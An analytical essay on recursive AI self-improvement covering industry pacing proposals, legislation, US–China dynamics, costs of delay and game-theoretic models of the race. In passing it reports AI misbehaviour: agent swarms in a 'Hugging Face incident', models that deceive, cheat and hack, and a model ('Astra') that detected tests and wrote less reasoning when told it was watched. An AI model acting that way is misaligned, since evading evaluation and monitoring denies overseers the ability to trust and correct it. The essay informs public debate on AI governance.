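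Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the second week of the month. He warned that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team, said that companies were racing to build machines much smarter than humans while "underinvesting in safety". He planned to work on independent AI evaluations. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, says Coxon's very public departure brought the safety debate to a general audience.

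Leaving a job at a frontier company means giving up pay and influence over what the company does next, which is a much greater sacrifice than signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed. That makes it harder to accuse Coxon and Benton of talking up their employer's product, but it doesn't make their beliefs true.

On 12 September Amodei went further than the June essay and the July letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. One of his two reasons was RSI. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry, linking to Pachocki's OpenAI essay *An Alien Mind*. He said RSI should go ahead "very carefully, if at all".

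Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no probability for this, so it is hard to tell how much the case for slowing down depends on it.

Amodei opposed the pause that campaigners called for in 2023 because he thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared learning from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so he now thinks researchers could learn a great deal from them with more time. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment would greatly reduce the risk.

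The essay proposes a plan in three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so they could watch how it trains models and report incidents. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

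The New Indian Express opinion column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third is the proposed "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement (RSI), which Amodei modelled on SALT, the Cold War talks that led the United States and the Soviet Union to cap their nuclear missiles. The column objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Amodei had conceded that developers might get around limits on the inputs to AI development. Evaluators inside the companies could see what outsiders cannot, but a foreign government would have to let them in.

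Altman replied the same day that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. He said it had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised outside evaluators the same access. Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also gave his support.

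Altman took on one specific obligation in his endorsement, but Musk took on none. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases would have little effect on RSI, since the feedback loop depends on research inside the company. Berkowitz adds that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres.

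### November: a number for the speed limit

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, contains the plainest statement on RSI from the head of a frontier company. Like Ord, he treats RSI as a spectrum that includes work AI has done for years, such as writing code to filter data. He uses "full RSI" only for models building their successors with no human intervention or understanding. He says that AI may soon be capable of this, and that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any AI company to do it.

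He wants a law that would make companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next ones. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Compliance would be easier to check than the rate of self-improvement, because an evaluator inside the company would only have to know when a model finished training and what it has worked on since. The rule is one of five principles he proposes for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing frontier AI development more generally.

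Anthropic immediately adopted a smaller version as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It is also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

The AI Futures Project, which models AI progress, has estimated what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

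| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, if kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The figures are medians of very wide distributions, and those for the legal waiting period rest on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. In the same model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. Lifland suspects that this estimate is slightly too low. He welcomes the 14-day wait as practice but wants a longer one, and he thinks it would be best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

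Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He had earlier compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei to someone suggesting 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes that AI needs six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case a 14-day wait for each would add 84 days.

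Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In the June essay he had been more open to a pause, as long as other leading developers verifiably joined it. The two positions are compatible if in November he was rejecting only a pause that some developers would ignore. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi wishes Amodei would say whether he would want a pause that bound everyone, and finds no explanation in the November essay of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely.

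Zvi also writes that employee-like access has fallen somewhat short of what was promised, because companies have intellectual property to protect. The redactions in METR's October assessment of Anthropic are consistent with this, though outsiders still learned more from the assessment than from the company's own publications.

### What the companies did in the meantime

OpenAI's public goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist signed a letter about the danger of automating AI research while leading the company's research. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since he may want to build such a system and also want governments to have a way to slow or stop this work in place before the system works. There is no deadline for putting that in place.

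Altman said that the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios reports. In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez writes that OpenAI halted Astra's main training run for a few weeks while it tightened its security and ran more safety tests. She calls the decision expensive and admirable.

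The tests did not settle whether the model was safe. Around half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested, so good behaviour in the tests might not carry over to real use. When testers told the model that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less of it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. She also points to a clause OpenAI added to its safety framework in 2025, under which the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause could let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone, which is what the July letter's signatories fear.

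Companies whose leaders warn about automating AI research have meanwhile continued to do it. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said in April that its GPT-5.5 model had helped optimise the cluster of chips it runs on, and that one change made the model generate text more than 20% faster. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that an agent based on Claude was researching how to supervise more capable models. Anthropic would count this as safety work, and a rule like its 14-day wait would not forbid it, because that rule covers only research meant to increase capabilities. Some research serves both purposes, and the company must then decide whether the rule applies.

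Investors have kept paying for growth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reports that Anthropic's June essay appeared when the company was valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public. By September, The New Indian Express put the expected value of the listing at more than $2 trillion. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* discusses the warnings alongside a $20 billion funding round at xAI. Anthropic has since gone public at $83 a share. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's second essay. Investors evidently did not expect the 14-day wait or the training delay to harm the business much.

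### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some people suspect that AI companies' warnings are advertising, because saying that a product might escape human control implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Alberto mentions that the September essay could be read as a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's share sale, but decides to take Amodei at his word.

Other critics suspect lobbying. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted to scare governments into passing rules that would suit it. Berkowitz reports that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya made a similar charge in September 2026, saying that Amodei was making a case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic.

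The dispute over open models gives that charge some context. Four days before the July letter, a group of companies led by Microsoft published a defence of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. They argue that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure and give a few providers control of critical technology. Anthropic did not sign. It replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but Amodei warned that people could use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Strict rules on open-weight models would also remove some of Anthropic's cheaper competition, whatever the company's reasons for wanting such rules.

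President Trump, who called fear of AI a "hoax", unintentionally defended AI companies that call for regulation when he asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation and shape it to their benefit. On that theory, Anthropic would want rules that cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic.

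Amodei's proposals fit the theory only partly. He wants any federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every rule. A company that wanted protection from lawsuits and stricter states would ask for the opposite. Mandatory testing, though, would be a small burden for Anthropic because, as Zvi notes, the major companies already test their models before release. The waiting period is a better test of the theory, since it would slow the companies furthest ahead, including Anthropic. How much it would slow them depends on its length, and Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one it recommends for the law.

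Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that people have accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. He replies that the company has tried to put caution before speed and prudence before profit, but outsiders can't verify most of that. The behaviour of ordinary staff is better evidence that the warnings aren't just marketing. Employees of several competing companies signed the July letter, and most of those companies would have gained little from a campaign to promote one of their rivals. Staff who own shares could still gain from excitement about the whole industry, but that doesn't easily explain Coxon's warning, because he gave up his job to make it.

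The charge of self-interest also doesn't show that the warnings are wrong, since Amodei could profit from a warning and still be right. Self-interest is a good reason to look for evidence from people with no financial stake. Some exists, such as METR's findings on acceleration at Anthropic, though METR relied on the company's data and needed its permission to publish.

### The claim that no one can slow down alone

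Lawmakers regard the danger as real and criticise the companies for racing ahead anyway. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, published by the New York State Assembly on 3 September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws, including Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law in the Assembly, call the recent misbehaviour of AI agents "a warning shot to us all". They write that if researchers cannot reliably keep their models from going rogue, much of the digital infrastructure and many of the essential systems that society depends on are at risk. They do not suggest that the companies have exaggerated the danger.

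The companies usually answer that none of them can slow down by itself. Axios calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Rodriguez says that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Gao, who wants a slowdown more than most, also says that no actor is willing to stop alone.

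AI companies can slow down alone, but so far they have been willing to do so only for short periods. OpenAI halted a major training run by itself, and Anthropic has delayed one and adopted a waiting period without a promise that anyone would follow. Favaro and Clark say that a single company could pause immediately. The companies have a stronger argument when they question whether a long unilateral pause would make the world safer, because a rival with worse safeguards might take the lead.

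Schulman's suggestion that the companies start designing mechanisms voluntarily would test how much competition constrains them. Amodei supports this in part. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies can and should set standards together while legislators work on laws, and that permanent evaluators would make this easier to verify. He also wants the government to grant an exemption from competition law, because an agreement among competitors to limit how fast they improve their products could break it.

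That leaves the companies dependent on the government, as the July letter's signatories had said they would be. In September, Sarah Heck, who runs public policy at Anthropic, asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. Trump refused a slowdown the same month, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration later moved closer to the companies' position. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators.

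## The arguments for allowing, slowing or banning self-improving AI

Scientists and campaigners have proposed limits on recursive self-improvement (RSI) since at least 2017, and their demands have grown stricter as the technology has come closer to being built.

### From safety measures to a ban

In 2017, technology executives, academic AI researchers and futurists met at Asilomar in California to agree on principles for AI. Vincent Conitzer, a game theorist and one of the academics there, recalls in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that a woman who joined his table began by asking when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. Academics mostly avoided such speculation then, but the final text included recursive self-improvement (RSI). Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems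 "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity.

Nearly anyone could agree to the Asilomar principle on self-improving AI, because it doesn't specify which measures are strict enough or who checks them. The word "designed" also leaves a gap, because a company could say it designed a model to write software for customers, even if it also uses the model to build the next one. According to the California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles*, 1,797 of the 5,720 people who signed were AI or robotics researchers.

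Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a firmer limit in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reports that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, one of China's top computer scientists. The first of the five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". This also covers creating a new system of similar or greater ability.

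This red line applies to every system, whatever its purpose. It covers the ability to self-improve, so a developer could cross it before any self-improvement took place. Under the scientists' proposal, developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will stay within the limits, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. Senior Chinese officials who heard the proposal the next day were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

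The weak point is human approval. Conitzer worries that people might approve each step of a process they no longer understand, because an AI system argues that it is safe. He compares them to judges deciding on bail, who tend to defer when a computer labels someone "high-risk" without much explanation. A company whose staff approved every new model this way would arguably comply with the Beijing text.

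The Superintelligence Statement of 22 October 2025 was the first of these texts to call for a prohibition. Its single sentence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the work has "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* that the first signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and the Trump ally Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the statement, has since counted more than 106,000 signatories.

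That sentence would forbid superintelligence but does not directly address RSI, the method that the Asilomar and Beijing texts restricted. A company could therefore let its models build their successors as long as it stopped short of superintelligence, although nobody knows how far such a process would go. Stuart Russell, who signed both this statement and the Beijing one, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

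The policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the statement didn't explain how to carry out a moratorium, which would be difficult. According to the Center for AI Safety, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that a public consensus gives people a reason to work out the details. Ball, who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that a loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He may not have changed his mind about the statement, since someone can believe in the danger and still doubt that anyone could enforce a ban.

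### What a law would forbid

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with prison sentences of up to 20 years and a federal agency that would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. Their summary covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which arguably describes models already on sale. The bill they introduced later that month is narrower. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it targets AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

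Two other provisions of the bill matter more for RSI. One would restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. The other would pause work on advanced AI, which generally means systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Leading models passed that threshold years ago, so no company could legally train or fine-tune a frontier model in the United States during the pause.

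The pause has no fixed length. A president hostile to AI could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty, and one friendly to the industry could end it quickly with weak rules. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supports the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* says the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although 68% of likely voters backed the proposal in a poll that Common Dreams covered.

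Representative Ro Khanna, another Democrat, wants to ban self-improving AI itself until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). His ban would cover AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. It would probably not affect most current practice, because people at the companies still set the goals. It would burden the industry much less than the Sanders–Casar pause, but a company could comply for a long time by keeping a person nominally involved.

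Other members of Congress would let development continue under conditions. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the bipartisan Frontier Act, under which licensed independent organisations would assess AI companies, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power would help only if the secretary recognised the danger while people could still stop the process.

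It is also hard to say which conditions would be enough. In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group asked to list specific, achievable conditions for going ahead with RSI. One member refused to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure the resulting AI would not send out probes and take over most of the universe.

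Conitzer thinks they were imagining different outcomes. RSI might produce a stronger version of today's AI that mostly stays inside computers, or AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in ways people can follow. It might also produce AI that people could understand no better than a dog understands its owner's choice between moving to Japan and moving to Turkey. Better cybersecurity would help in the first case but do little in the last. He concludes that clearer thinking about the scenarios should itself be a condition. The lack of clarity is a serious problem for anyone who wants to allow RSI under conditions, but the conditions may still be possible to meet.

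### Putting superintelligence off until 2040

The most detailed plan for delay appeared in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its recommendation as a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, by ten years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group and used to work at OpenAI, thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues, because progress would be too fast and the systems' work too complex to follow, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan, known as Plan A, would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research.

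*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the plan begins with a pause, in which each country declares its computing infrastructure and new training runs stop while the governments negotiate. The two countries then take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move existing chips into data centres that both can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains why this might work even if the countries don't trust each other. Only a few companies can design or make AI chips, the largest data centres are too big to hide, and sales records show where most of the other chips went. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them.

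Training then resumes under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise together. Companies must publish everything except their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so outsiders can "check the AI company's homework", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look*. In the mid-2030s development stops at systems about as capable as the most brilliant humans. These systems work on alignment in heavily guarded data centres, and nobody builds anything stronger until it is solved.

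Alexander also explains why the plan does not stop AI permanently. Arms control treaties tend to break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find. Someone could also use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed to secretly build a superintelligence, though the group calculates that this would take more than a decade.

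That last estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If training efficiency kept doubling every four and a half months, roughly its recent pace, then in a little over two years 1.5% of the chips could do what all of them can do now. The plan would slow research, which is a reason to expect a longer wait. But it also calls for companies to publish their algorithms, which would help anyone with hidden chips. Keeping the algorithms secret would hinder hidden projects but make it harder for outsiders to catch a dangerous project inside a leading company.

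Critics have mainly questioned whether the plan is politically realistic. A columnist at Semafor wrote that it reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. A reader of the group's announcement doubted that politicians would accept the group's view of AI, and thought a government that did might simply take over the companies. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right course even when the audience probably won't listen. The plan shows that a long delay is conceivable, but it requires two governments to make an agreement that one of them has publicly rejected.

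### Going ahead because China would not stop

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the Trump administration's main reason for going ahead. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause", and if China pulled ahead "nothing else matters", according to an Axios report on the companies' appeals for a slowdown. If he is right, an American pause would do little to reduce the risk of an accident, which could still happen in China, and would give the military and economic advantages of advanced AI to an authoritarian government. Amodei shares some of this worry, so he leaves agreements with authoritarian states to the last of his three steps.

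Donald Trump reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. He told reporters on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). In April, Bessent had put the lead at three to six months, as the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans* reports. A country with a large lead could slow down for a few months and still be ahead. If its lead were only three months, it could not do this, but it also could not be confident of winning, so it would have more to gain from an agreement that restrained both sides.

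Both men assume that the winner would control what it built. If an American company lost control of a self-improving system, the United States would suffer along with everyone else, even if it had built the system first.

China would not necessarily refuse to stop. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements in favour of controls. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control". In September the country's main standards body for AI described a trend towards recursive self-improvement and called for vigilance about whether AI might "exceed human anticipation and control". These statements are not commitments, and MIRI, a research institute that wants an international ban, chose ones that support its case. China is also behind in AI, so it has an interest in asking the leading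 country to slow down. But the same interest would make a deal attractive to China, because it would do better if neither country won the race than if it lost.

*US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that in May the two governments were at least discussing guardrails, and planned a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models. The protocol would not limit either country's own research. Trump ruled out closer cooperation in September on the grounds that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". By that reasoning, the United States should refuse a deal even if China offers one, which is much harder to defend than Bessent's position.

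Milder rules need not make a country fall behind in AI. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, points out that Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing regulated them. This is good evidence against the claim that any regulation means losing the race, but it is little help in predicting the effects of a pause in frontier training, which China has never imposed.

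The administration also trusts the companies to be careful. Trump said in late September that their executives would not let anything go wrong because "their companies are at stake". His former AI adviser David Sacks wrote in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that a company that finds its unreleased models frightening should slow down without asking anyone's permission. He added that it already faces massive liability if its products enable a damaging cyberattack. This argument works well for harms that a company could pay for, but a company can't lose more than it owns, so a firm worth $2 trillion has the same amount at stake whether it causes $2 trillion of damage or destroys civilisation.

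### What waiting would cost

Delaying AI also harms people if it would have cured their illnesses. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who makes this point more forcefully than many opponents of regulation, calls preventing technological progress historically one of the worst bets a society can make, and says it leads to poverty and mass death even in small doses. Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, also continue during a delay, and advanced AI might reduce them.

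About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8 billion. Suppose advanced AI would prevent one death in ten from the day it arrived. Delaying it by a year would then mean 6 million deaths that it could have prevented. A 0.075% risk of killing everyone would cause the same number of deaths on average, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, the reduction would have to exceed 0.75 points for a one-year delay and 7.5 points for a ten-year delay. The ten-year figure is more than the 5% chance that the median AI researcher gave in 2023 for extinction or similar disempowerment.

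The calculation counts only people alive today. Including future generations would favour waiting, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while a delay would only postpone the cures. But supporters of delay still have to say how much safer each extra year would make the world. Alexander accepts this and expects further delay to stop being worthwhile after some decades, once the risk from AI has fallen and the other dangers have had more time to cause harm.

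People also disagree about how much a pause would delay AI's benefits. The Semafor columnist thinks that, with more data centres, existing AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today. Alexander expects a slow, safe path to bring a cure for cancer by 2035. If he is right about how powerful AI will become, most people would hardly notice the delay, but if AI turns out much weaker, slowing it would postpone modest benefits without preventing a catastrophe.

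### The view that the danger is speculative

Others doubt that there is a catastrophe to prevent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", which spreads gradually and which people can keep under control. A reader of Astral Codex Ten recalls them also arguing that the best preparations for superintelligence are quite different from those for a normal technology. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long maintained that language models lack the grasp of the physical world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence needs. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has also dismissed the risks as overblown, though his company sells AI chips and would lose sales in a slowdown.

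In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) gives a mathematician's case against runaway self-improvement. He accepts that AI systems can improve parts of themselves. Some rewrite their own coding tools, and Google's AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the model it runs on, but people set the objective and designed the framework in each case. He compares recursive self-improvement to the creation of life from simple chemicals. Chemists can make many of the components, but after seventy years they still cannot get them to sustain one another, and reactions that work separately may fail together.

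Klainerman's deeper doubt is whether AI can be original. AI gets better at goals that people give it, and he asks what goal could have led a machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He thinks those who predict an intelligence explosion should explain how AI could produce new concepts at an ever faster pace. This reverses the burden of proof in the Beijing statement, whose signatories wanted developers to show that their systems were safe.

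His argument is strongest against the idea that AI will soon surpass people at everything. It is weaker against the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe, which can run on many ordinary improvements to code, data and algorithms. AI companies have the advantage of starting with a research process that already works and gradually taking people out of it, whereas the chemists have never had a working cell built from scratch. AI can also now do more than routine work. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Klainerman replies that proving a theorem is different from inventing a theory.

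In a small experiment as an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could. It did so from a single prompt, and when he asked for a better model, it tested a range of improvements. The new model was far weaker than the one that made it. AI can already carry out many of the steps of training a language model by itself, but this experiment is no evidence that it can build something better than itself.

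Scepticism about recursive self-improvement is a good argument against a precaution with major downsides, such as a pause on all frontier training, but a poor one against a narrow ban on closed loops, in which AI improves itself without people. Someone who believes such loops can't work would lose very little from a ban on them.

### Why a party that fears RSI might start it anyway

Conitzer shows that the race is only sometimes a prisoner's dilemma, though people often call it one. In his model, two parties (companies or countries) each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement (RSI). A party that starts gains a benefit of 1, and all other payoffs are measured relative to that benefit. Each RSI process also does expected damage *r* to both parties. If neither starts, both get 0.

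Suppose first that the damage adds up, so two processes are twice as dangerous as one. Whatever the other party does, a party that starts a process gains 1 and suffers an extra *r* in damage, so it will start if *r* is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is worse than if neither had started when *r* is above ½. Conitzer works through three values of *r*.

| Expected damage *r* | What each party does | Result for each | Result if neither starts |
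|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | Starts | +½ | 0 |
| ¾ | Starts | −½ | 0 |
| 3/2 | Holds back | 0 | 0 |

Only the middle row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties start RSI and regret it. In the last row, starting RSI does a party more harm than good, so neither needs an agreement to hold back. This version therefore can't explain why anyone would start RSI if they think the damage exceeds the benefit.

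Conitzer's second version can. He supposes that RSI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second process then adds no danger, because one is enough to cause the disaster if there is going to be one. With *r* at 3/2, the payoffs to A and B, in that order, are these:

| | B starts RSI | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts RSI** | −½, −½ | −½, −3/2 |
| **A holds back** | −3/2, −½ | 0, 0 |

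If B holds back, A does better by holding back too (0 rather than −½). If B starts, A faces the full danger either way, so it does better to start as well and get the benefit (−½ rather than −3/2). Both holding back and both starting are therefore stable, because neither side gains by switching alone.

Conitzer's payoffs imply that A does better by starting if the chance that B will start is more than one third, though he does not calculate this threshold himself. Starting gives A −½ whatever B does, while holding back gives A an average of −3*p*/2, where *p* is the chance that B starts. For any *r* above 1, the threshold is 1 − 1/*r*, so a party that put the damage at ten times the benefit (an illustrative figure) would start only if it were more than 90% sure that the other would. Bessent expressed that kind of certainty when he said that the Chinese "won't pause".

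Conitzer compares AI companies to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a single candle will burn everything down, so once one neighbour has lit a candle, the other may as well light one too. He thinks it would be crazy for both to end up lighting candles, and that people would only do so out of habit, having always lit tiny, harmless candles until the shops sold only huge ones. AI companies may likewise be continuing their routine of constant progress into a much more dangerous stage.

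A verifiable agreement would be very effective in the flammable house. Each party wants to hold back as long as the other does, so inspections only have to bring each party's suspicion of the other below the threshold, and no threats are needed. An agreement would be harder to make work in the prisoner's dilemma because, when *r* is ¾, a party that knows the other is holding back still gains ¼ by starting. The agreement would need either a penalty greater than ¼ or inspections quick enough for the other party to respond by starting too, which would turn the cheat's gain into a loss of ½.

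The model leaves out the special harm of falling behind, which is what Bessent fears most. This harm can be added, with a value of 1 purely for illustration, to the version in which damage adds up and *r* is 3/2. If B starts, A then gets −2 by starting and −5/2 by holding back, so it starts. If B holds back, A still prefers to hold back. The fear of falling behind China turns a game in which neither country would start into one like the flammable house, where both do best under an agreement that each can check. Bessent's argument is then a reason to race only if no such agreement is available. A big enough prize for getting there alone would change the result again, because each country would be tempted to start even if it were certain that the other would not.

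Real parties may also disagree about *r*. Someone who puts it at ¼ would rather both parties start than neither, and would not agree to stop under any inspection system. Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, may hold a similar position. Conitzer thinks nobody understands RSI well enough to say what *r* is.

### Who may accept the risk for everyone else

Even if a company had good reasons to believe that RSI was a bet worth taking, it would be betting with other people's lives. When the Superintelligence Statement came out, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, complained that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". Sen. Bernie Sanders made the same objection in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, saying that people throughout the world must determine their future, not "a handful of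 Big Tech oligarchs".

Companies regularly impose risks on strangers, as when airlines fly over houses or chemical plants operate next to towns. People mostly accept this because the risk to each of them is tiny, the law limits it, and survivors can sue. Those who object strongly can also move away. None of this would help much against a self-improving AI that escaped human control, and nobody can leave the planet. In his example of neighbours in a flammable house, Conitzer had to assume that they would always get out alive. Otherwise, the sensible thing would be to leave as soon as the other lit a candle.

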